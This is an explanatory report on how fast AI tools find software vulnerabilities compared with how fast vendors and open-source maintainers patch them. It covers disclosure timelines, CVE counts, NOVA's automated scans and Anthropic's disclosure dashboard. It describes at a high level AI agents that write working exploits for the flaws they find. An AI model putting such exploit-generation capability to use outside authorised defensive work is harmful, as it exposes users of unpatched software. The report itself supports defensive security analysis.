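# Forecasting the gap between how fast AI finds flaws and how fast institutions fix them

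## What are the steps between finding a flaw and fixing it?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, for example to read private data or run commands on somebody else's computer. To protect users once a flaw is found, somebody has to confirm that it is real, write a correction (a patch), publish it, and get it onto every machine that runs the faulty program. AI has made finding flaws much faster. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, reports that Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for vulnerabilities in widely used products, now finds several a week in targets where it once found a few a year. The forecasting problem is whether the people who fix flaws can keep up and, if not, how far behind they will fall. The same problem arises for AI models and for biological safeguards, such as the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. But software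 has by far the best records, and the vocabulary comes from software.

### The life of one vulnerability

A programmer introduces a vulnerability by making a mistake in the code, which may go unnoticed for years. Then an attacker, a researcher, the vendor's own staff or, now, an AI agent discovers it. A well-meaning finder reports it to the vendor, the company or volunteer maintainers responsible for the program. The vendor acknowledges the report and begins triage, which means checking whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and who must fix it. The vendor then releases a patch, and someone discloses the flaw by publishing a description of it. Some users install the patch within hours, while others never do. Attackers may exploit the flaw at any point after they learn of it.

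Kymberlee Price and Jake Kouns (2015), in *Stranger Danger! What is the Risk from 3rd Party Libraries?*, wanted exact names for these events. The usual measure at the time, "days of risk", started the clock at public disclosure and so missed the stretch between discovery and fix, which could last months. Their Vulnerability Timeline and Exposure Metrics framework (VTEM) has nine dates. It begins with the day the flaw entered the code and the day someone discovered it. Three dates belong to the vendor: when it heard of the flaw ("vendor informed"), when it replied ("vendor acknowledged") and when it released a fix ("vendor solution"). The rest are the dates of public disclosure, of a fix from some third party, of a published exploit, and of the fix's installation at a given organisation ("solution implemented"). An exploit is working attack code. From these dates VTEM derives its intervals,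 which Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, set out as subtractions:

- vendor response time = vendor acknowledged − vendor informed
- time to patch = vendor solution − vendor informed
- total time to patch = vendor solution − discovered
- time of exposure, for one organisation = solution implemented − vendor solution

*BHUSA15* (2015), a set of notes on the talk, also describes a longer interval called the total time of exposure, which runs from discovery until the customer has the fix in place. One case in the talk shows why this interval is useful. A vendor finished a patch but held it back for the next version of the product, which left its customers exposed for 451 days, however diligent they were.

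VTEM dates the publication of an exploit but not observed exploitation. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, added dates for observed exploitation, but in their first measurement 40% of these were really dates on which someone had published attack code. After they corrected this, the median delay from exploitation to patch, among flaws exploited before they were patched, dropped from 39.5 days to 10.6.

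Most of the other dates never become public. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy looked at 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They found a disclosure date for 98% of them and a patch date for 15.7%, but no report or acknowledgement dates. So outsiders can't use open records to compute VTEM's time to patch for any of these flaws. Most published statistics still measure from disclosure, eleven years after Price and Kouns objected to doing so.

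The stages also don't always run in order. In open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, people often report bugs on a public page. *Vulnerability Identification by Harnessing Inter-connected Multi-Source Information* (2026) cites a finding by Pan and colleagues that 98.7% of such reports appeared before formal disclosure, with a median lead of 13 days, and that 39.9% contained steps for an attack. Shared components add another stage. After a maintainer fixes a component, every product built on it still needs an update. Project Zero's head, Tim Willis, calls this delay the "upstream patch gap", according to CyberScoop.

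Two public catalogues supply most of the data. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability a number, and held about 418,000 records in November 2026. The catalogue is incomplete. According to the *BHUSA15* notes, the video library FFmpeg had 191 CVE entries but had fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, and some vendors did not request numbers for flaws below a mid-range severity score. In the other catalogue, KEV (Known Exploited Vulnerabilities), the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists flaws that attackers have used; other organisations keep similar lists. A KEV date records when CISA listed the flaw, which can be long after attackers began using it. CISA gave 287 flaws the same date when it launched the catalogue in 2021.

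### Coordinated disclosure and the 90 days

Publishing a flaw at once helps attackers before a patch exists, but a finder who tells only the vendor may wait indefinitely for a fix. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder reports the flaw privately, then publishes it after an agreed period, often 90 days. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a study by Bilge and Dumitraş that shows both dangers. Using data from 11 million computers, it identified 18 flaws that attackers had been using in secret for 312 days on average. Once the flaws were public, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

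The deadline is meant to make vendors patch faster. Project Zero (2019) explained that its researchers had earlier tried coordinated disclosure without a deadline and had worried about how long patches took. With the deadline, vendors fixed 1,629 issues within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period, together 96.9% of all issues. The other 60 became public without a patch.

From 2021, Project Zero's *90+30 policy* also gave users time to install patches. If a vendor patched within 90 days, the team waited 30 more days before publishing the details. On 13 November 2026 Project Zero replaced this with a simpler policy, "Full X", under which it publishes the details X days after the report, whether or not a patch exists. X is 90 now, and will fall to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. The effect of the change depends on how fast the vendor patches.

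| Rule | Details public if the patch comes on day 47 | Details public if the patch comes on day 83 |
|---|---|---|
| 90+30 | day 77 | day 113 |
| Full 90 | day 90 | day 90 |
| Full 60 | day 60 | day 60, 23 days before the patch |
| Full 30 | day 30, 17 days before the patch | day 30, 53 days before the patch |

For the moment, then, the faster vendor actually gains a little secrecy. The pressure comes later.

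Silvanovich's reasons are that several parties, some malicious, are now likely to find the same bug, and that attackers with language models can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) makes much the same point about rediscovery. For reports from 1 January 2027, the company will allow 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 for the rest. It will still withhold full technical details for 30 days after a patch, a delay that Silvanovich thinks creates a false sense of secrecy.

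Vendors object to short deadlines. Some told Project Zero that an aggressive deadline would push its reports ahead of more serious ones from elsewhere, and that vendors who could not meet it might stop trying. Project Zero adopted the phased timetable as a concession to these concerns. *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026) presents the software company Red Hat's position that the speed of AI should not override a process that depends on people and trust.

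As disclosure deadlines shorten from 2027 on, some of the change in measured time to exploit will come from the policy alone. Analysts usually measure time to exploit from public disclosure to the first known exploitation, and the number is negative if exploitation came first. Suppose attackers begin using a flaw 50 days after its finder reported it, and disclosure falls exactly on the deadline. The time to exploit is −40 days with a 90-day deadline and +20 days with a 30-day deadline, even though the attackers did the same thing in both cases.

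Sources also define "zero-day" and "n-day" differently. "Zero-day" originally referred to the number of days the vendor had known about the flaw, as RAND notes. Google Threat Intelligence Group now uses it for a vulnerability that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. An n-day is usually a flaw that attackers exploit after its fix or disclosure is public. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) uses disclosure as the cutoff and counts any later exploitation as n-day. If details leak on Monday, attacks start on Tuesday and the patch arrives on Friday, Google would classify the flaw as a zero-day, while the study would classify it as an n-day. Google's definition is more useful to defenders, who mainly want to know whether a fix existed.

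### An example: CVE-2026-1731

BeyondTrust sells software that lets support staff control computers remotely. At the end of January 2026, an AI agent built by the security company Hacktron found a flaw in this software that let an attacker run commands without logging in. The flaw had a severity score of 9.9 out of 10. The agent used variant analysis, a search for patterns that resemble flaws already found elsewhere.

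| Event | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Discovered | 31 January |
| Vendor informed and acknowledged | the same day as each other, by 2 February |
| Patch in place for cloud customers | 2 February |
| Disclosure, with a patch for customers who run their own servers | 6 February |
| First attacker group observed | by 10 February |
| Exploit published by the security firm Rapid7 | by 12 February |
| Five more attacker groups observed; KEV listing | by 13 February |
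| Solution implemented everywhere | no date |

The discovery date comes from Intel 471, a threat-intelligence company. *Pre-auth RCE in BeyondTrust*, by Jaiswal and Pedhapati, who found the flaw, describes the vendor's response. Help Net Security's *BeyondTrust fixes easy-to-exploit pre-auth RCE vulnerability* covers the later events. Google counted one group of attackers within four days of disclosure and five more within seven, as Greig (2026) reported in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*. Other attackers may have started sooner without Google seeing them.

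BeyondTrust did very well by VTEM's measures. Its response time was less than a day, and its time to patch for cloud customers was at most two days. Those customers were safe four days before the public heard of the flaw. But Jaiswal and Pedhapati counted about 8,500 internet-facing installations on customers' own servers, and the owners of any without automatic updates had to apply the patch by hand. They had at most four days to do so before the first attacks that Google saw.

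Hacktron had withheld the technical details to give them more time. Rapid7 still published an exploit within six days by working from the patch, which supports Silvanovich's side of the argument about secrecy. The case also shows roughly how far off KEV dates can be. The time to exploit is seven days if measured to the KEV listing, but four days or less if measured to Google's observation.

### Three things that "gap" can mean

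People who say that fixing lags behind finding may mean any of three quantities. The first is the difference in rates, which is flaws found per day minus flaws fixed per day. The second is the backlog, which is the number of flaws found but not yet fixed. The third is the exposure window, which is the number of days a given system stays open to attack through a given flaw. These three don't always rise and fall together.

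Fixes can get faster while more flaws stay open. In an invented example, a maintainer receives 10 reports on the first of each month and fixes all of them in 20 days. Then an AI scanner raises the number of reports to 40. With an AI assistant, the maintainer now fixes 25 of them in 5 days, but the other 15 need a redesign of the program and stay open.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per month | 10 | 40 |
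| Fixes per month | 10 | 25 |
| Median time to fix | 20 days | 5 days |
| Difference in rates | 0 per month | 15 per month |
| Backlog after six months | 0 | 90 |

The maintainer can truthfully announce that the median fix is four times as fast while the backlog grows by 15 every month. This is true even if the median includes the flaws that the maintainer hasn't fixed. When all 40 reports are ranked by time to fix, with the unfixed ones last, the middle of the ranking still falls among the 25 quick ones.

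The size of the backlog also depends on whether one counts the vendor's unfixed flaws or its customers' unpatched servers. After BeyondTrust fixed a flaw on 6 February, its customers still had thousands of servers to patch.

### Medians, means and survival curves

The median is the middle value of a ranked list, and the mean is the total divided by the number of cases. The two often differ widely for delays in security. Householder and colleagues, whose study Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite, examined 3,164 vulnerabilities with public exploit code and found that the median time to publication of an exploit was 2 days and the mean was 91. Five invented delays of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 448 days give the same median and mean, and the one slow case accounts for nearly all of the mean. The median describes the typical delay, but a forecaster estimating the total days of exposure needs the mean, because the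 slow cases contribute most of those days.

A survival curve shows the whole distribution, which avoids having to choose a single summary figure. It starts at 100% at an event such as a report or a disclosure, and gives the share of cases still open at each later time. After Bonhomme and Dulaunoy set aside unreliable dates, their data yield a small curve of 59 vulnerabilities whose recorded patch came after the recorded exploitation.

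| Days since recorded exploitation | Flaws still without a recorded patch | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 100% |
| 1 | 54 | 92% |
| 7 | 32 | 54% |
| 30 | 10 | 17% |
| 90 | 3 | 5% |
| 489 | 0 | 0% |

The curve crosses 50% at the median, 7.6 days. A steep stretch means many flaws are being fixed, and a long flat tail means a few flaws stay open for a long time. The area under the curve equals the mean. For the invented maintainer with 40 reports a month, the curve would fall to 37.5% on day 5 and then run flat, showing a backlog that the median doesn't reflect.

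This curve reaches zero only because every flaw in it has a patch date. Another 3,166 vulnerabilities had an exploitation date but no recorded patch date, though many of them surely have patches. The starting dates are also imprecise, since for 50 of the 59 flaws the starting date is the day a catalogue listed the flaw.

If a flaw is truly still open when the data end, a survival curve can include it without guessing when the fix will come. Suppose a vendor fixes four of ten flaws by day 10. Two of the six still open are only ten days old, so their later outcome is unknown. Of the four older ones, the vendor fixes one by day 20. The estimated share still open on day 20 is 6/10 × 3/4, or 45%. Dropping the two young flaws would have given 3/8, about 38%, and made the vendor look faster than the evidence warrants. Exploitation data have a similar problem, called right truncation, because attackers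 have had less time to use recent flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* deals with this by following every vulnerability for the same number of days and leaving out any too recent for that.

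## How fast is AI finding software flaws?

The dates when flaws are discovered are mostly not public, so analysts count the CVE entries and patches that follow, or rely on totals that companies publish about their own searches. All of these figures rose steeply in 2026, but it is much harder to establish how much of the rise is due to AI.

### Disclosures and patches

Google's threat analysts counted 5,045 vulnerability disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, Greig reported. A few vendors, including Oracle and the router company Totolink, accounted for many of the year's disclosures. Someone may have found any of these flaws weeks or years before it was disclosed.

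Microsoft publishes most of its fixes in a monthly batch known as Patch Tuesday. Its release note for July 2026, reproduced in *July 2026 Security Updates* (2026), lists 622 flaws in Microsoft products and another 428 in Chromium, the open-source code underneath its Edge browser. The 622 flaws were more than three times June's total, which was itself a record, according to The Record's *Microsoft smashes Patch Tuesday record for second successive month*. Counts vary depending on what they include. Krebs on Security (2026) counted 570 flaws in the same release, and Sophos' *July Patch Tuesday only feels endless* counted 575.

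Microsoft told Windows users in July to expect more fixes in each release because AI was helping defenders find more problems, but it has given few supporting numbers. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday on Pace to Break Annual Vulnerability Record* (2026) reports that an internal AI system called MDASH found 16 of the roughly 137 flaws fixed in the May release, or about 12%. Outside researchers and Microsoft's other teams found the rest, and some of them surely used AI too. Microsoft did not say how many of July's flaws AI tools had found.

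### Why CVE counts are a poor measure of AI discovery

Several hundred organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, can issue CVE numbers. Many are vendors that number the flaws in their own products. If one hires more staff or widens its remit, the CVE total goes up even when nobody has found anything new. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) found large shifts of this kind between the first four months of 2025 and the same months of 2026.

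| Issuer | January–April 2025 | January–April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 785 | 4,313 | +449% |
| VulnCheck | 26 | 837 | +3,119% |
| Chrome | 52 | 252 | +385% |
| Mozilla | 73 | 176 | +141% |
| MITRE | 1,823 | 1,293 | −29% |
| Patchstack | 3,219 | 1,828 | −43% |

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, had enlarged its team and was giving CVE numbers to old advisories that lacked them. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, had begun numbering flaws that no other issuer claimed. Gamblin estimated that GitHub's increase alone made up more than half of the catalogue's growth, and that the number of newly discovered flaws was growing more slowly than the count suggested.

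At GitHub, however, a good part of the increase must come from new reporting. Madison Oliver Ficorilli, a manager there, wrote in an April post quoted by Cyber Daily that the number of people reporting flaws had more than doubled, as had the number of projects they reported on, and that no one reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the volume. But GitHub's CVE count rose 5.5-fold, and twice as many reporters would explain less than half of that. The published figures don't show whether each reporter sent in more, perhaps with AI's help, or late numbering made up the difference.

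Late numbering is a weaker explanation for what happened after April. In May, Gamblin projected about 5,500 CVEs for August if issuers carried on as they were, and Google's August count was nearly double that. Google's January figure was already 18% above Gamblin's, but a difference of that size wouldn't explain the August gap.

The timing of publication also adds noise to the counts. On 25 March the catalogue gained 619 entries, largely because Patchstack, the Linux kernel team and Apple all published batches that day.

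Other distortions make the count too low. Coordinated disclosure keeps most new discoveries secret at first. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had reported 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source projects by May, but VulnCheck could match only 126 published CVEs to them by July. Mozilla's Firefox 150 browser release fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with AI, but Mozilla had published only 176 CVEs from all sources in the first four months of the year, so at least 95 of the 271 had no CVE of their own by the end of April. Flaws that a company finds in its own unreleased code may never get a CVE.

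Duplicates mostly inflate the number of reports. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Ken Williams of the technology company Broadcom described firms that find a flaw internally and then receive the same finding from outsiders months later. Some participants said their incoming reports had risen tenfold or more, while a minority had seen no meaningful change. Participants also complained of false positives, and several noted that wrong reports now look as professional as correct ones. A tenfold rise in reports may therefore mean a much smaller rise in distinct, real flaws.

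The most direct approach is to count only the flaws whose finders credit AI. For VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) merged a personal tally of CVEs credited to Anthropic with the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative's tracker of AI-assisted discoveries, which gave 1,061 vulnerabilities. Even if all of them dated from the first half of 2026, they would make up about 3% of the more than 35,000 CVEs that vendors published in that period.

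That share is surely too low, because a finder who used AI need not mention it. It is also unclear how much AI help is needed for a flaw to count as found by AI. In *The First CVE Wave* (2026), Garrity quotes Naveen Sunkavally, who found a flaw in the messaging software ActiveMQ and described the work as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human". Chrome's disclosures had risen 563% by mid-May, and Garrity suspected AI but could not confirm which tools Google had used.

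### What companies found in their own code

Searches inside companies avoid some of these problems, since the company knows which tool found each flaw. In April 2026, through a programme named Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software. After a month they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

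Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 of high or critical severity. Cloudflare's usual rate isn't given with this count, so we can't tell how much the pace increased. Mozilla's 271 fixes are about twelve times the 22 vulnerabilities that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found and Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. But both searches used AI, so this ratio compares two models (and two amounts of effort), not AI with people working alone.

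Figures from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, show how much estimates of AI's speed depend on the measure. The company said that AI models had done a year's worth of penetration testing, meaning authorised attacks on its own systems, in under three weeks, a speed-up of at least 17 times. One of its releases had over five times the usual number of patches. But by mid-May its count of CVEs (publicly listed flaws) for the year was up only 37%. That 37% figure includes months before the work began and excludes flaws the company had found but not yet published.

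Findings also need checking. Independent firms and Anthropic's own staff assessed 1,752 of the open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved that rating. In other searches, a smaller share of findings was confirmed. By August, the security firm Trail of Bits had reported 2,036 potential bugs in 70 open-source codebases and confirmed 1,357 of them, or two thirds. Mythos Preview listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed in curl, a data-transfer tool that many AI scanners had already examined, but only one proved to be a real vulnerability, and it was of low severity.

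### The NOVA scan

The largest published search comes from Palo Alto Networks. *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* (Zou, 2026) describes NOVA, a system that scanned 3,915 open-source projects in two months and produced 14,090 confirmed findings. For each project, AI agents read the code and its history and list places where an outsider's input might reach a dangerous operation. Other agents write a working attack for each promising candidate. The system then replays the attack in a clean environment and rejects the candidate if the flaw doesn't trigger. People take part only in the final review.

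The findings were very unevenly spread. The last column below divides findings by projects.

| Language or ecosystem | Projects | Findings | Findings per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript/TypeScript | 2,197 | 2,836 | 1.3 |
| Go | 1,636 | 3,281 | 2.0 |
| C/C++ | 39 | 1,925 | 49 |
| PHP | 17 | 2,740 | 161 |
| Java | 14 | 1,784 | 127 |
| Ruby, Python, Lua, Perl and others | 12 | 1,524 | 127 |

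The 82 projects in the bottom four rows, about 2% of the total, accounted for 57% of the findings. Many of the 82 were large web platforms and servers, while most of the JavaScript and Go projects were small packages. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply NOVA's average of 3.6 flaws per project by the number of projects in the world.

Only 85 of the 14,090 findings matched flaws in public sources. Most of those appeared two to eight weeks after NOVA had found them, so other people were evidently searching the same code. The true overlap is probably larger, since other finders' discoveries may still be under embargo. The share of findings rated high or critical was 28.6% under version 3.1 of the standard severity scale and 39.7% under version 4.0. Palo Alto Networks, which also sells protection against unpatched flaws, used its own system to confirm the findings. Replaying each attack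 is good evidence that a bug exists, but maintainers may disagree about whether it matters.

Zou compares NOVA with OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has fuzzed open-source programs since 2016. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. OSS-Fuzz had helped find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by August 2023, or very roughly 120 a month. NOVA found about 7,000 a month, about 60 times as many. But only 1,121 of its findings, or 8%, belong to the types that fuzzers find easily, and for those types the ratio is closer to five. Most of NOVA's gain came from logic flaws that fuzzers seldom catch, such as a missing check on whether a user may see a file.

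### Finding flaws and exploiting them

A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring different models, should give a cleaner measure than any of these counts. The research group Epoch AI gathered the evidence on Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and reached different conclusions about the model's ability to find flaws and its ability to write exploits for them.

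The evidence on exploitation was clear. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index and plotted the scores against time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which the best models could still improve much. CyberGym, a well-known test from the University of California, Berkeley, contains 1,507 historical vulnerabilities. The model receives a description of each one and must write an input that crashes the unpatched version of the program but not the patched version. The test therefore measures whether a model can reproduce a known flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74%, and Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview has essentially saturated the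 test. The highest achievable score is about 95%, because about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to use.

SCONE-Bench, from Anthropic, comes closer to measuring discovery. It gives a model the code of 405 smart contracts (programs that handle money on a blockchain) that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025, and the model must find and use the weakness in each. Mythos Preview succeeded on every vulnerability tested, so this benchmark can't distinguish it from better models either.

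A year earlier, the Berkeley team had also used agents to search 188 open-source codebases for unknown flaws. The agents found 17, according to NYU Tandon's *AI agents are getting better at writing code*. NOVA found 14,090, but it searched about twenty times as many projects and used several models together in an elaborate system, so the increase may overstate the progress since then.

Differences in effort are also why Epoch AI could not say how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of high and critical CVEs exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The security company AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that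 Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large codebase. The curl project is better evidence of what older AI tools can find, because they had already led to hundreds of fixes there and left Mythos Preview little to find.

Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that, in outside tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber matched Mythos Preview at finding bugs.

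A test on a fixed budget would settle much of this, but companies rarely publish what a finding costs. The Glasswing figures allow a crude estimate. If the partners had spent all $100 million in credits in the first month, their 10,000 serious findings would have cost about $10,000 each. They probably spent much less, but the estimate leaves out the cost of the staff who ran the searches and checked the results.

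NOVA's developers compared models directly on 14 projects. The most productive model found 235 confirmed vulnerabilities, 185 of which no other model found. The least productive found 139, including 93 that no other model found. So running a second model over the same code finds many more flaws even if neither model has improved, which supports Epoch AI's caution about spending.

### How large is the acceleration factor?

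The acceleration factor, written *k*, is how many times faster people find flaws with AI than without it. No published study has measured it while keeping the people, code and budget the same. The available comparisons are less controlled, and their results vary widely.

| Who | Comparison | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| All vendors | Disclosures in August against January 2026 | 2.1 |
| 21 notable organisations | High and critical CVEs in April and May 2026 against the 2025 baseline | 2.4 and 3.6 |
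| Palo Alto Networks | Patches in one release against the usual number | over 5 |
| Several Glasswing partners | Their own estimates of how much faster they find bugs | over 10 |
| Mozilla | Firefox 150 against Firefox 148, both with AI | about 12 |
| Palo Alto Networks | A year of penetration testing in under three weeks | over 17 |
| Project Zero | Several flaws a week against a few a year | about 30 to 50 |

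The last row is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it counts "several" as three and "a few" as three to five. It describes an elite team that chooses its own targets.

For published flaws across the industry, an increase by a factor of 2 to 4 is a reasonable estimate, though some of that reflects how flaws are numbered and some would have happened without AI. For a well-funded company that searches its own code with the best models, a factor of 5 to 20 fits the reports, most of which come from firms that sell AI or security products. For a project like curl, which earlier AI tools have searched thoroughly, one more model adds little, so the extra factor is close to 1. There is no comparable estimate for attackers because they don't publish their discoveries.

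The higher figures may not last. They mostly come from a first search with a strong model through code that had built up flaws for years, and Garrity doubts whether the surge in disclosures will continue once the models have searched the main codebases. Spending also matters, because a company that finds ten times as many flaws on ten times the budget has *k* = 10 per month but *k* = 1 per dollar. The monthly figure determines how much work reaches the people who write fixes, but only once the findings are reported, and most of Anthropic's 23,019 findings had not been reported by late May.

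## How fast do software maintainers write and release fixes?

Few organisations publish both how many flaws they report and how many of those get fixed. Anthropic (2026) does so for the open-source flaws that its Claude models find, on a dashboard updated several times since May. The latest counts are from 2 November 2026, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) was still using them on 30 November.

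### From candidate to patch

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 1,451 | 3,635 |
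| Patched | 97 | 629 |

A candidate is a distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a Claude model has produced and nobody has checked yet. Six outside firms do most of the checking, which involves reproducing the problem, judging its severity and writing a report for the maintainer. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the dashboard's May totals to a security mailing list the day after they appeared, and pointed out that the dashboard uses "disclosed" to mean reported to the maintainer, not made public.

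Of the 6,009 confirmed flaws in the November column, only 1,862, or 31%, had been reported to a maintainer. The share is not 85%, as dividing the column's 5,087 reported flaws by its confirmed flaws would suggest, because 3,225 of the reports went directly to maintainers without outside review. In some cases this was because maintainers had asked for everything at once. Some of these direct reports may be wrong.

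That leaves 4,147 flaws that the firms have confirmed and Anthropic has not reported to maintainers, more than three times the 1,259 in May. Some will never be reported, because "confirmed" includes bugs that someone else had already reported. But Anthropic says many are waiting only because there aren't enough people to handle them. These are in addition to the reported flaws that maintainers haven't fixed yet.

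### Reports and patches per day

The two readings are 164 days apart. In that time Anthropic's count of reports rose by 3,491, or 21.3 a day, and its count of patches rose by 532, or 3.2 a day. The difference in rates was about 18 flaws a day, and the backlog of reported flaws without a patch tripled from 1,499 to 4,458.

Over the same months, the backlog grew even though the patched share doubled from 6.1% to 12.4%, so the share alone could make the programme appear to be catching up. The share rose because maintainers released 15 patches for every 100 new reports, compared with 6 per 100 up to May. The other 85 reports were added to the backlog. To keep it level, maintainers would have had to release patches 6.6 times as fast.

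Counts from late August divide the period in two. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the number of vulnerability candidates and patches at that point, and *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the number of candidates reviewed.

| Per day | 22 May to 26 August | 26 August to 2 November |
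|---|---|---|
| New candidates | 33 | 174 |
| Candidates reviewed | 32 | 20 |
| Patches | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Candidate flaws arrived five times as fast in the later months, while patching stayed at about three a day. Nobody has checked most of the newer candidates, so the number of real flaws may have grown less than fivefold. Even so, these figures offer little evidence that more findings lead to more patches.

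Maintainers are also replying to a smaller share of reports. They had acknowledged 91% of reports by May but 71% by November, and the number of unanswered reports rose from 145 to 1,452. Some of those were probably only days old when Anthropic counted them.

Anthropic holds reports back, so the 21.3 reports a day do not measure how fast Claude finds flaws. By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down so that they had time to design patches. Under its current policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it a large number of findings. The backlog of 4,458 has therefore built up even though Anthropic already limits what goes into it.

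### What the patch count leaves out

The 629 patches are probably an undercount. Many projects fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic then has to find the fix by searching the code with Claude. In *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, Malcolm (2026) looked up three flaws that Anthropic had publicised in February. None appeared to have a CVE number, and two did not appear in the projects' releases. But the backlog would still have grown since May unless Anthropic missed at least 2,959 patches, between five and six for every one it counted.

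The definition of "patched" also varies a little. On the dashboard, it means that the maintainer has created and released a fix, but in the glossary of Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it means only that a patch has "landed", which usually means that it has entered the project's code. Users may then wait weeks for the release.

Maintainers will choose to leave other flaws unpatched. They may agree that a bug is real but not fix it because it lies outside what the project promises to protect or in code that an attacker can't normally reach. The outside firms count such bugs as confirmed, so the backlog of flaws that somebody ought to fix is smaller than it looks. Anthropic doesn't publish how many of the 4,458 are in this group. If such bugs made up the same share of reports in May and November, though, the backlog of flaws that ought to be fixed also tripled.

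Many of the reports were still within the 90 days that Anthropic's policy allowed, so it would be unfair to call them late. But the 1,596 reports sent by 22 May were all at least 164 days old by 2 November. Even if all 629 patches had gone to this group, 967 of its reports (61%) would still have been open. The real number could be lower only if Anthropic has since removed many of the early reports as duplicates. On 16 November, Anthropic confirmed that some flaws of high or critical severity had passed the 90-day limit without being made public, and it gave their maintainers 30 more days.

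Between the October and November updates, Anthropic found that many of its reports described the same bug as another of its reports, and it stopped counting the duplicates. It never corrected the May total in this way. If that total includes duplicates, fewer than 1,596 distinct flaws had been reported by May, and the number has since risen by more than 21.3 a day.

The most misleading figure is the two weeks that Anthropic gave in May as the average time to patch high- and critical-severity bugs found by Mythos Preview. Maintainers had by then patched 75 of the 530 such bugs reported to them. The average leaves out unpatched bugs, so it describes the fastest 14%. Two weeks is far from typical for reports in general. By a rough calculation, if 21.3 reports arrived each day and each took two weeks to fix, about 300 would be open at any moment, but 15 times that many were open in November.

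### Doubts about the data

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) noted that Anthropic was finding many vulnerabilities, some of them dangerous, and that almost none had a patch. He wrote of the May figures, "There's something fishy about the data that I don't understand," and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem.

According to the dashboard, only 7% of the candidates had reached a maintainer by May, so nobody outside Anthropic and its reviewers could have patched the rest. The dashboard also has a ledger where Anthropic publishes a hash for each finding, a short fingerprint computed from the finding's details. Anthropic releases the details when the disclosure period ends, and anyone can then recompute the hash to check that the finding was not rewritten. By November the dashboard listed 95 CVEs by name, in programs that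 include OpenSSL, PostgreSQL and the Linux kernel. One of them is CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had featured in its original announcement. VulnCheck had looked for it in the ledger in June and not found it.

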